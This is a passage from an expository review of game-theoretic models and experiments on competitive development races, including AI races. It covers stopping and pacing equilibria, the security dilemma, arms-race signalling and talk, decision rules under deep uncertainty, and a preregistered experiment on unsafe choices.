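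A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. In the static model with public information, equal rivals are in the most dangerous position. In this model, a state that catches up gains knowledge that lets it compete more safely. Stafford and colleagues found that this effect is stronger when enmity is high and the laggard's primitive version has a good chance of working. If either is low, the laggard waits, so catching up makes the race more dangerous by giving it a reason to compete. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by deploying sooner, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

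Their other main result is that a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one of their numerical cases, enmity is 0.3 and a weaker version of the technology causes a disaster in 5% of attempts. If the most powerful version causes a disaster in more than about 20% of attempts, neither state uses it, but below about 17% both use it at every stage. Under the model's rules, lowering that rate from 22% to 16% raises the risk over the whole race from about 4% to about 17%. Even lowering it to 5% would leave the total slightly above 5%, still higher than the original 4% or so. When enmity is high, the states often use the most powerful version already, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk.

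These figures describe the safest equilibrium, which the states might fail to reach. They also depend on both states knowing the chance of disaster precisely enough to tell 17% from 20%. Enmity has a more consistent effect in the model, where lowering it never increases the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may work better than helping one side catch up or pull away.

### Copying whatever succeeds

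In *To regulate or not*, players tend to imitate those who earn more instead of calculating their best strategy. A population of 100 players races in pairs, and each race has *W* rounds. A safe player pays a small cost each round and advances at normal speed. An unsafe player pays nothing and advances *s* times as fast, but loses all its winnings with probability *p*. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first player to finish gets a large prize, which the two share if they finish together.

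If *W* is small, the prize matters much more than the benefits along the way. Let the prize be worth 1 for each round that a safe player needs to win it. At *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.6, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| Safe player gets | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe player gets | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe players share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe players share it and finish sooner, but they lose everything with probability *p*, so their average is (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or 0.3. Safety is better for everyone whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. For safe play to spread by imitation, however, it has to earn more on average than unsafe play in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If *p* is between them, everyone would be better off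 playing safe, but unsafe play spreads.

This range contains two of the games introduced earlier. The payoffs in the table form a prisoner's dilemma, because unsafe play earns more against either kind of opponent. When *p* is between 0.67 and 0.78, the game is a stag hunt instead, and a population of only safe players could sustain itself. Unsafe play still has the advantage in a mixed population, because a safe player earns nothing against an unsafe one.

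Retaliation doesn't help in a short race, because a player that starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move falls behind in the first round and never catches up. When *W* is very large, the benefits of each round matter more than the distant prize. Players whose unsafe work might be discovered then do better by always playing safe, or by playing safe for as long as their opponents do. In some long races with little danger, safe play spreads even though everyone would earn more by taking risks.

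Safety also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same game on networks in which each player competes only with its neighbours. The results hardly changed when every player had the same number of neighbours, but unsafe play became much less common when a few players had many neighbours and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry through a few of its members.

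According to the basic model, regulation would do harm when the chance of disaster, *p*, is below 0.33, because the rewards of speed outweigh the danger. But this conclusion counts only the players' winnings. People outside the race who might also be hurt would see a one-in-three chance of disaster very differently. Imitation is also a poor guide to a race that happens only once. Players can learn from failures if many similar races take place and the losers survive, but there may be no second race for a technology that transforms the world. Experimenters have since had people play a version of the game.

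### Stopping for good

In the short evolutionary race, a response to an unsafe rival comes too late. The result is different if a firm can see its rival stop and then stop as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, after which it can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. While the frontier is moving, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can arrive at any moment, at a rate, called the hazard, that depends on how advanced the frontier is. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep the profits from what they have built.

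A firm that continues for a short time raises its future profits by some proportion, but it risks losing all of them. It should therefore continue as long as the proportional gain per unit of time exceeds the hazard. The gain depends on the rival's level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the final frontier lies between two bounds:

- The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. They call this firm a monopolist.
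- The upper bound is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to advance no further.

The proof of the upper bound depends on each firm seeing the other stop. If both firms have reached the bound and one stops, the other faces a rival that really is standing still, so it prefers to stop too. Either firm can therefore end the danger for both by stopping. If it continued, its rival might advance as well and the danger would last longer, so no firm goes past the upper bound.

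The lower bound holds because a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm still running therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist does. The firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times, both short of it. They can't plan to stop together any earlier, because each would do better by continuing alone for a while.

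The bounds can be far apart. In a simple example, two firms at levels *x* and *y* share a fixed prize, and the first gets e^*x*/(e^*x* + e^*y*) of it (a logit share). The hazard at level *t* is 0.1*t*. For a firm whose rival is still at 0, the proportional gain is 1/(e^*t* + 1), which equals the hazard at about *t* = 1.6, the lower bound. For a firm level with its rival, the gain is one half, which equals the hazard at *t* = 5, the upper bound. The total probability of disaster by level *t* is 1 − exp(−0.05*t*²), which is about 12% at the lower bound and 71% at the upper bound.

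These numbers do not come from Fudenberg and Koh, whose own examples mostly use a hazard that grows exponentially. The numbers meet the conditions for both bounds, because the hazard never falls and the proportional gain from progress shrinks as a firm pulls ahead and grows with the rival's level. A later result on slow detection also requires a limit on how high the hazard can rise, which these numbers don't meet.

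Because the prize in this illustration is fixed, the firms gain nothing collectively by advancing. They could split it equally at the start with no danger, so even the 12% is due entirely to competition. Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist isn't an example of restraint either, since it still takes market share from its motionless rival. If technology also made the prize larger, the firms would collectively gain something in return for some of the danger.

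A technology that is less dangerous at each level can be more dangerous by the time the firms stop. If the hazard is twice as high, 0.2*t*, the upper bound falls to 2.5, and the total risk at that point is 46%. If it is half as high, 0.05*t*, the firms may go on to *t* = 10, where the total risk is 92%. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of effect.

This depends on the risk ending when research ends. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk persists after both firms stop, its growth matters instead of its level. A firm facing a high and steady risk can't escape it by stopping and has less of a future to protect, so a higher level of background risk makes the race longer.

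### Transparency and trust

A firm gains much less from stopping if it stops in secret or its rival is slow to notice. Until the rival notices, it keeps advancing and taking profit from the firm that stopped, and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay before the rival finds out. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, although there are others in which they stop. With short delays and a limit on the hazard, the firms always stop eventually. They may overshoot the upper bound, since each would like the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay gets shorter.

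Next, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that each firm knows its rival is rational. With some probability, the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. Two rational firms can then coordinate either by stopping together at a date both expect, or by one stopping first and hoping the other follows when it finds out.

How much transparency and trust they need depends on the values assumed. The first column of the table below uses Fudenberg and Koh's example, with its rates read as yearly. The second is a milder case calculated with the same formulas. Both use a 10% discount rate.

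| | Severe danger | Milder danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard while racing | 1 | 0.05 |
| Growth in profit from a firm's own progress | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Fall in profit from its rival's progress | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Average delay beyond which two rational firms may race forever | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| Trust below which firms always race forever, even with instant news | 5% | 44% |

Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational. In the severe case, a year of racing brings a 63% chance of disaster, so even a small chance that the rival will follow makes stopping worthwhile. In the milder case, a firm that gives its rival only a 40% chance of being rational will race until disaster strikes, even if both firms are rational and would prefer to stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a lack of trust more damaging than slow news because it can rule out every equilibrium in which the firms stop,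 which slow news alone never does in this setting.

When trust is fairly low, faster news that a rival has stopped can make matters worse. It helps a firm that stops first, because its rival responds sooner. But it also gives each firm more reason to break a plan to stop together, since the firm can keep racing briefly until it confirms that the other has stopped. In the severe case with trust at 8%, rational firms can stop together if news takes more than about 28 months on average, and stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than about seven months. If the average delay is between these two values, the firms race until a disaster occurs.

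In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public information about capability raised the risk. Transparency about conduct is different because a firm that learns whether its rival has stopped can match its rival's choice.

### Pausing and resuming

If a firm can start again after stopping, the argument for the upper bound fails, because one firm's stop doesn't settle what the other will face. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, studies this case. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the level that safety research has reached. When the frontier is above that level, the hazard is positive and may grow with the gap, and pausing doesn't end the danger until safety research catches up. Pacing means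 holding the frontier to the speed of safety progress.

Let full-speed development raise a firm's profit at rate *α* and lower its rival's at rate *β*. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival's slower progress gives some of the loss back. A leader that slows alone while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. Comparing the hazard with these two amounts gives three regions:

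- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the safety threshold can't sustain permanent pacing. They are in a deadlock.
- Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Except at the lower boundary, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing isn't. A leader would gain by staying level with safety for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

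The comparison uses the actual hazard if it is constant above the safety threshold. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the firms instead use an "effective" hazard, the constant level that would make endless racing equally bad. The results also assume that firms respond only to current positions, not to the history of the race.

Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 6% a year and lowers its rival's by 3%. With a constant hazard, the boundaries are:

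| Speed of safety progress *g* | Racing only, if yearly hazard is below | Pacing only, if yearly hazard is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

At a hazard of 1% a year, racing is the only equilibrium if safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If safety advances at 0.8 of that speed, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at 0.9 universal racing no longer is one. Faster safety research favors pacing because firms have to slow down less to match it. A higher hazard also favors pacing, as does greater patience if the hazard grows with distance. But if the hazard grows in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can go.

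A yearly hazard of 1% adds up to a 26% chance of disaster over 30 years of racing, yet firms in the first row of the table still prefer to race. They count only their own lost profits, and they discount profits in the distant future. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be possible at lower hazards.

Pacing also has to begin early. If the frontier is already above the safety threshold, the firms must first pause until safety catches up, and during the pause they lose growth while remaining in danger. With *g* at 0.5 and a hazard of 2%, they prefer to keep racing if the pause would have to exceed about 21 months.

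Firms can sustain pacing by threatening that if either departs from the plan, both will race forever. In the middle region the threat is credible, since racing is the best response to a rival that races. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose rivals can see a new system only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the whole lag and build a lead that its rival's later response can't remove. With *g* at 0.5 and a hazard of 2%, firms can sustain pacing with lags of up to about four and a half years. At a hazard of 1.6%, closer to the lower boundary, the limit is only about ten months. Above the upper boundary, pacing is possible at any lag, and below the lower one it is impossible however short the lag.

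*Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems, follow their research. In this model, earlier disclosure never hurts, because each firm knows that the other is rational. But it may not be enough to prevent a race, because with a lag of any length, joint racing remains an equilibrium even where pacing is possible.

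### When nobody knows the hazard

Like the static models, both papers assume that the firms know and agree on the odds of disaster, which here means they know how the hazard depends on the level of technology. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can also see exactly how far safety research has come.

In the logit illustration, a mistake about the hazard changes the outcome considerably. If both firms underestimate the hazard, believing it is 0.1*t* when it is 0.2*t*, they may go on to *t* = 5, where the true risk of disaster is 92% instead of the 71% they expect. If they overestimate it, believing it is 0.2*t* when it is 0.1*t*, they stop by *t* = 2.5 and the true risk is at most 27%.

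Firms that are uncertain about the hazard also learn about it as they race. Suppose they think it equally likely that the hazard is 0.2*t* and that there is no danger at all. Their average estimate at the start is 0.1*t*, as in the original illustration, but each step without a disaster makes them more confident that the technology is harmless. As long as they survive, the hazard they perceive never rises above 0.18, while the gain from going on remains 0.5. The upper bound therefore disappears, and they may never stop. If they never stop, disaster is certain if the technology is dangerous, so the overall chance of disaster is 50%. Fudenberg and Koh's proofs don't cover this case, because they require a hazard that never falls.

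Firms that dislike unknown odds, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did, might plan for the worse possibility and stop by 2.5. Uncertainty about the hazard can therefore lengthen a race if firms take their survival as a sign that the hazard is low, or shorten it if they plan for the worse possibility.

Firms may also disagree about the danger. In the example with safety progress at half speed, a firm that puts the hazard at 1% a year prefers joint racing, while a firm that puts it at 2% prefers joint pacing. The more worried firm can't get joint pacing, even if it sees its rival's conduct clearly. A rational but optimistic rival that keeps racing will look much like the "crazy" type. Sharing evidence about the danger, if any exists, could then help more than monitoring. Pacing also requires the firms to agree on how far safety research has come, since otherwise they have no agreed limit against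 which to check each other's conduct.

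## Models of doubt about a rival's intentions and about the stakes

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would both rather stop can race until disaster strikes because each suspects that the other will never stop. Scholars of international politics had long before described the same problem for armies and navies. Around 1950 the political scientist John Herz named it the "security dilemma", and the historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their suspicion of one another.

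*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma. A state that builds up its forces for protection usually also becomes better able to attack, so its neighbours have reason to worry whatever it intends. Before the First World War, for example, the British foreign secretary told his king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet would bring Britain no nearer to Berlin. The Germans replied that the British fleet could seize their colonies and their trade.

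The dilemma turns into a spiral when each side responds to the other's arms with more of its own. In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis attributed such spirals partly to leaders who don't understand them. A government that knows its own arms are defensive assumes that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's alarm as evidence of bad intentions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country planning an attack had cause to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would be evidence that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

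Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and call those that come from competition for security "tragic" spirals. Better-informed leaders could escape a spiral of misperception, but a tragic spiral can continue even if both sides understand exactly what is happening.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a state's rivals can tell its offensive arms from its defensive ones.

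Suppose a state can cancel each dollar its rival spends on attack with 50 cents of its own, and the rival responds in the same proportion. One extra dollar then leads to further spending of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the total never exceeds two dollars. If cancelling a dollar takes $1.20 instead, each response is larger than the last and the spending has no natural limit. An advantage for attack also favors whoever strikes first, so it is too dangerous for a state to wait for clear evidence about its rival.

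Combining the two variables gives four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Most dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | The dilemma remains, but all sides can often be fairly secure. Most of history fits here. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states needn't alarm each other, but aggression may pay. | Safest. Aggressors reveal themselves and are unlikely to succeed. |

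Leaders act on the situation they believe they are in. Before 1914, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, as in Bismarck's wars, and raced to mobilise first. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. Their mistake about the technology had the same effect as distrust.

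His main example of a weapon whose purpose rivals can recognise is the submarine-launched nuclear missile. In the 1970s these missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use for hunting other submarines. Each superpower could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles could destroy other land-based missiles, so a rival couldn't tell what they were for. Rivals have the same difficulty judging a research programme when a single discovery would serve both attack and defence.

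Jervis considered the fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that could survive a broken agreement can wait to see what its rival does, but a state that a single surprise could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's geography protected it well enough that it could ignore small disturbances on the Continent. Austria's geography left it vulnerable, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics.

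### Trust and costly signals

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a build-up can make a rational rival more afraid even without any misperception. In his model, some states are greedy and others only want security, and neither side knows which kind it faces. For example, suppose a state is 70% sure that its rival only wants security. If greedy states always build and security seekers build 30% of the time, seeing the rival build should lower that confidence to 41%.

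Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as a state's estimate of the chance that its rival would rather cooperate than exploit it. A state can raise its rival's trust by showing restraint that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating.

A reassuring gesture has to lower a greedy state's payoff more than a security seeker's, as the payoffs of the first section show. Suppose a security seeker has the payoffs of the stag hunt, a greedy state has those of the prisoner's dilemma, and the other side will race unless reassured. Reassurance raises the security seeker's payoff from 1 to 3 and the greedy state's from 1 to 4, so if a gesture lowers both payoffs equally, the greedy state has more reason to make it. But if scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack lowers a security seeker's payoff by 1 and a greedy state's by 3.5, only the security seeker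 will do it. This works only if the other side can tell which weapons those are, which is Jervis's second variable. The gesture also has to be small enough that a security seeker could survive making it to a greedy rival.

### How a little fear spreads

In Kydd's 1997 model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reached a much bleaker conclusion by allowing for every degree of willingness to arm between these two types.

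In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each has a cost of building, *c*, which it alone knows. The cost includes money, but also whatever else the leader would give up or dislike about building. A government that builds while its rival doesn't gains *µ*, and one that fails to build while its rival does loses *d*:

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
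|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
| **Don't build** | −*d* | 0 |

If the rival builds with probability *p*, a government gets (1 − *p*)*µ* − *c* on average from building and −*pd* from not building. It therefore builds when *c* is below *µ* + *p*(*d* − *µ*).

Suppose *µ* is 0.1, *d* is 1, and every cost between 0 and 0.95 is equally likely. The roughly 10.5% of governments with costs below 0.1 build regardless of what their rivals do. The rest most prefer that nobody builds. In 80% of pairings, both governments are of this more peaceful kind, and they would be in a stag hunt if they knew each other's costs.

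But they don't know. A government with a cost of 0.15 sees at least a 10.5% chance that its rival will build, which makes building worthwhile at any cost below 0.195. So 20.5% of governments will build. Knowing this, governments with costs up to 0.284 will also build, bringing the share to 29.9%. After 13 such steps, every government builds. The steps are stages of reasoning and take no time, so all the governments can arm at once without having seen a rival do so.

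Baliga and Sjöström proved that this is the only equilibrium if, for every possible *c*, the share of governments with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*. They call this the multiplier condition. It does not involve *µ*, so it can hold even when very few governments are truly aggressive. If *µ* is 0.01, only 1.1% would build regardless, but fear still spreads to everyone in about 40 steps.

How far fear spreads depends on how many governments are almost aggressive. Suppose *µ* is again 0.1 but low costs are rarer, so that the share of governments with costs below *c* is (*c*/0.95)². About 1.1% would again build regardless, but so few have costs just above theirs that fear can stop spreading when only 1.4% of governments build. Universal building is still an equilibrium, because any government that expects its rival to build will build too, but it is no longer the only one.

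Fear also stops spreading if some governments would rather go without the weapon even when certain that their rivals are building it. Baliga and Sjöström exclude this by assuming that every cost is below *d*. If costs instead range evenly from 0 to 2, with *µ* at 0.1 and *d* at 1, half of the governments would never build. About 5% would build regardless, and fear would raise the share that builds to only 9%. Making defeat less painful has the same effect, as Jervis argued. With the original range of costs, reducing *d* from 1 to 0.5 keeps the share that builds to 18%.

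The result therefore holds only if a rival's lead is worse than anything a government might spend or sacrifice to prevent it. It also requires considerable doubt about costs, because the multiplier condition would fail if each government's cost almost certainly lay close to a figure that both knew. But the governments know exactly how costs are distributed, which is far more than they would know under deep uncertainty, and each trusts the other to follow the reasoning to the end. If both stopped after three steps, 70% of governments would not build.

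Removing doubt about just one government is enough to break the chain. If A's cost becomes public and is above 0.195, as it is almost 80% of the time in the original example, there is an equilibrium in which A doesn't build and B builds only if it belongs to the aggressive 10.5%. Public knowledge of motives therefore makes this race safer, unlike public knowledge of capability in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

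### What talk can achieve

Suppose the governments can talk before they decide whether to build, but nothing they say binds them. Talk seems useless, because every government wants its rival not to build and will say whatever makes that most likely. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the obvious code, in which governments with low costs say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove", fails, and both governments build for certain.

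A less obvious code can work, provided that *µ* is small:

| Cost of building | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest ("very tough")** | Dove | Builds |
| **Somewhat higher ("fairly tough")** | Hawk | Builds unless the rival also said "Hawk" |
| **Highest ("normal")** | Dove | Builds unless the rival also said "Dove" |

The very tough governments say "Dove", as the normal ones do, because they hope to build unopposed. The fairly tough care most about doing the same as their rivals, and saying "Hawk" lets them find out exactly what their rivals will do. Normal governments don't say "Hawk" because it would lead them into more arms races. Once the fairly tough have identified themselves, the governments that say "Dove" have either very low costs of building or quite high ones. With no governments in between, fear can't spread from the first group to the second, so normal governments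 can take the risk of not building.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that as *µ* approaches zero, the chance that neither side builds can approach certainty. For the original example, with *d* at 1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.95, their equations give:

| *µ* | Would build regardless | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 33% | 26% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52% | 36% | 12% |
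| 0.001 | 0.1% | 77% | 20% | 3% |

Without talk, both governments would build every time in all three rows. Talk improves on that a lot, but even when only one government in a thousand is truly aggressive, it fails to prevent building almost a quarter of the time. Many of the failures are deceptions, in which a very tough government builds after an exchange of friendly messages. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with Hitler's naval agreement with Britain in 1935, which he didn't intend to keep. Every kind of government still does better on average than it would without talk. But the governments could also ignore the messages, and then all of them would build.

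In a later model, Baliga and Sjöström (*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, 2019) found that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the other side more inclined to give way. Jervis describes the extreme case as the game of Chicken, in which a clash is the worst result for both, so a side that expects its rival to stand firm backs down.

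### Choosing without probabilities

Every government in these models can assign a value to *p*, but under deep uncertainty a government can't, so it needs a decision rule that doesn't require one. Under maximin, it chooses the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, it chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best choice would have been.

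Suppose that A doesn't know whether its rival will race, or whether its own haste would cause a disaster. Its payoffs are:

| | Rival restrains, haste is safe | Rival races, haste is safe | Rival restrains, haste is disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | Defeat | 3 |
| **A races** | 2 | 1 | Disaster |

The recommendations then depend on which of the two bad outcomes A considers worse:

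| | Defeat −20, disaster −10 | Defeat −10, disaster −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result of restraint | −20 | −10 |
| Worst result of racing | −10 | −20 |
| Largest regret from restraint | 21 | 11 |
| Largest regret from racing | 13 | 23 |
| **Both rules recommend** | **Racing** | **Restraint** |

The regret of 21, for example, is the payoff of 1 that A would have got by racing minus the −20 it gets from defeat. Deep uncertainty is the same in both columns, so it can't determine whether racing or restraint is the better choice. The American debate about the hydrogen bomb shows the difference in practice. According to Jervis, supporters of a crash programme thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while opponents thought that the United States could safely fall behind.

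The table omits the possibility that the rival races and haste is disastrous. If the rival's haste is enough to cause the disaster, A can't prevent it. Suppose also that disaster (−20) is worse than defeat (−10), and that A is convinced the rival will race. Then either haste is safe or disaster strikes whatever A does. Maximin ranks the two actions equally, because both have a worst result of −20. Minimax regret favours racing, because A would never regret racing but would have a regret of 11 from restraint if haste turned out to be safe. Even a cautious rule can therefore favour racing when restraint wouldn't prevent the disaster.

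In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who know something about the odds but can't settle on one number. Such a person considers a range of probabilities, works out each action's average payoff under the probability least favourable to that action, and chooses the action with the highest result. The rule explains the answers Ellsberg collected. Someone who thinks that red balls make up between 40% and 60% of the unknown urn will treat a bet on either colour as having a 40% chance of winning, and so prefers the urn with 50 of each.

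In the stag hunt of the first section, a side that puts *p* somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 would act as if *p* were 0.6 and race, although the middle of the range favours restraint. But if it also can't rule out a 1% chance that its own racing will end in a disaster worth −20, racing becomes slightly worse than restraint on average, so it restrains. The choice depends on which possibilities a side includes in its range, and the rule doesn't specify those.

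The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar criticism of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it is real. He argued that precautions carry dangers of their own, so a principle that forbade every serious danger would forbid every course of action. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people think of some dangers and overlook others. "We can't risk losing" and "we can't risk a disaster" each have this flaw when used on their own, because each considers one danger and overlooks the other.

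People can overlook good outcomes too. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It set out what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither built. Under maximin, Britain should have built even if that case had been included, because a lone Russian railway was the worst result on the list. But nobody who read the memorandum would have thought of asking Russia to agree that neither would build.

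### When the rival really is hostile

Realists, who explain international politics as competition among states with no authority above them, object that racing is often the right response. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a great power can never be certain of another's intentions, now or later, and that nobody will rescue it if it guesses wrong. Its best protection is therefore to become as powerful as it can. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, likewise concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. In this view, states can race without misunderstanding each other, and explaining the security dilemma to them wouldn't end the race.

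Treating a hostile state as a frightened one can be disastrous. Many British leaders believed that the First World War had been an avoidable spiral, and Jervis thinks this made them too ready to believe that Hitler had only limited grievances. Arms control may not help in such cases either. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models states that race because their interests really conflict and they are unsure whether one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. His results support the complaint that agreements are hardest to reach when states need them most.

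The political scientist Charles Glaser accepts the realists' starting point but not their conclusion. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which others are usually advised to deter, from insecure ones, whose fears a build-up could make worse. A state that can't be sure its rival is harmless can't be sure the rival is greedy either, and racing against an insecure rival may create the enemy the state feared. In terms of the decision rules above, Mearsheimer considers the worst result of restraint but gives too little weight to the worst result of competition.

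In the same essay in Foreign Affairs, Glaser recalls arguing in 1995 that cooperation, or even one-sided restraint, can be a state's best option in an insecure world. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defences against each other's missiles. This preserved each side's ability to retaliate, and so to deter an attack. Neither had to believe that the other was peaceful, because a greedy rival would still have faced retaliation. This argument for restraint is much weaker when a rival could break the agreement and win outright before anyone could respond.

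## Experiments and simulations of races

The models in the last three sections predict what racers would do given certain payoffs and ways of reasoning. In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and watch what people do. They usually tell their subjects the odds, though, so most experiments study what Knight called risk.

### People in a race with private danger

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of the race from *To regulate or not*. Each participant played a company competing online against one other participant. In each round, both simultaneously chose between options labelled "safe" and "unsafe". A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending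 after each round, so nobody knew which round would be last.

A safe choice earned 1 point if the rival also chose safe and 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against a safe choice and 2 against an unsafe one. Whoever had gone further at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level split it. But a winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

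A setback therefore harmed only the player who had it. A player who lost the race kept all earlier earnings, however reckless he had been. In most of the models described so far, by contrast, a disaster ruins everyone. This experiment can't show how people behave when their own haste endangers others, or when a rival's haste endangers them.

The players also knew far more than real racers do. They could see their own and their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. They didn't know what the rival would do next or when the race would end.

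Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before they collected data. They expected people to choose unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict unsafe choices in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and willingness to gamble had almost no power to predict unsafe choices. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

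The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. People in this group chose unsafe 64% of the time, and in a simple comparison the difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant. But that comparison treats the two players in a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for the pairing and for age, sex, nationality and willingness to gamble.

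### Which game they were playing

The null result for 60% and 90% is more surprising than it looks, because the two groups faced very different incentives. For players who choose the same option in every round, the first section gave the expected payoffs of two safe players and of two unsafe ones. This table works them out for each group and adds the mixed pairs, with races lasting nine rounds on average:

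| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

At 10%, the game is a deadlock. Unsafe play earns more whether the rival is safe or unsafe, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, because safety is the better reply to a safe rival and two unsafe players do much worse than two safe ones.

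Under the threshold formula for stag hunts, a player at 60% should choose safe only if she thinks the chance of an unsafe rival is below about 32%. At 90%, the threshold rises to about 97%. A player who put the chance at 50% should therefore have chosen unsafe in the 60% group and safe in the 90% group, but participants chose unsafe equally often in both.

However, players could also mix safe and unsafe choices. A player facing an always-safe rival can choose unsafe once, take a half-step lead and then play safe to the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice carries a 10% risk and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the experiment, even when the danger is greatest.

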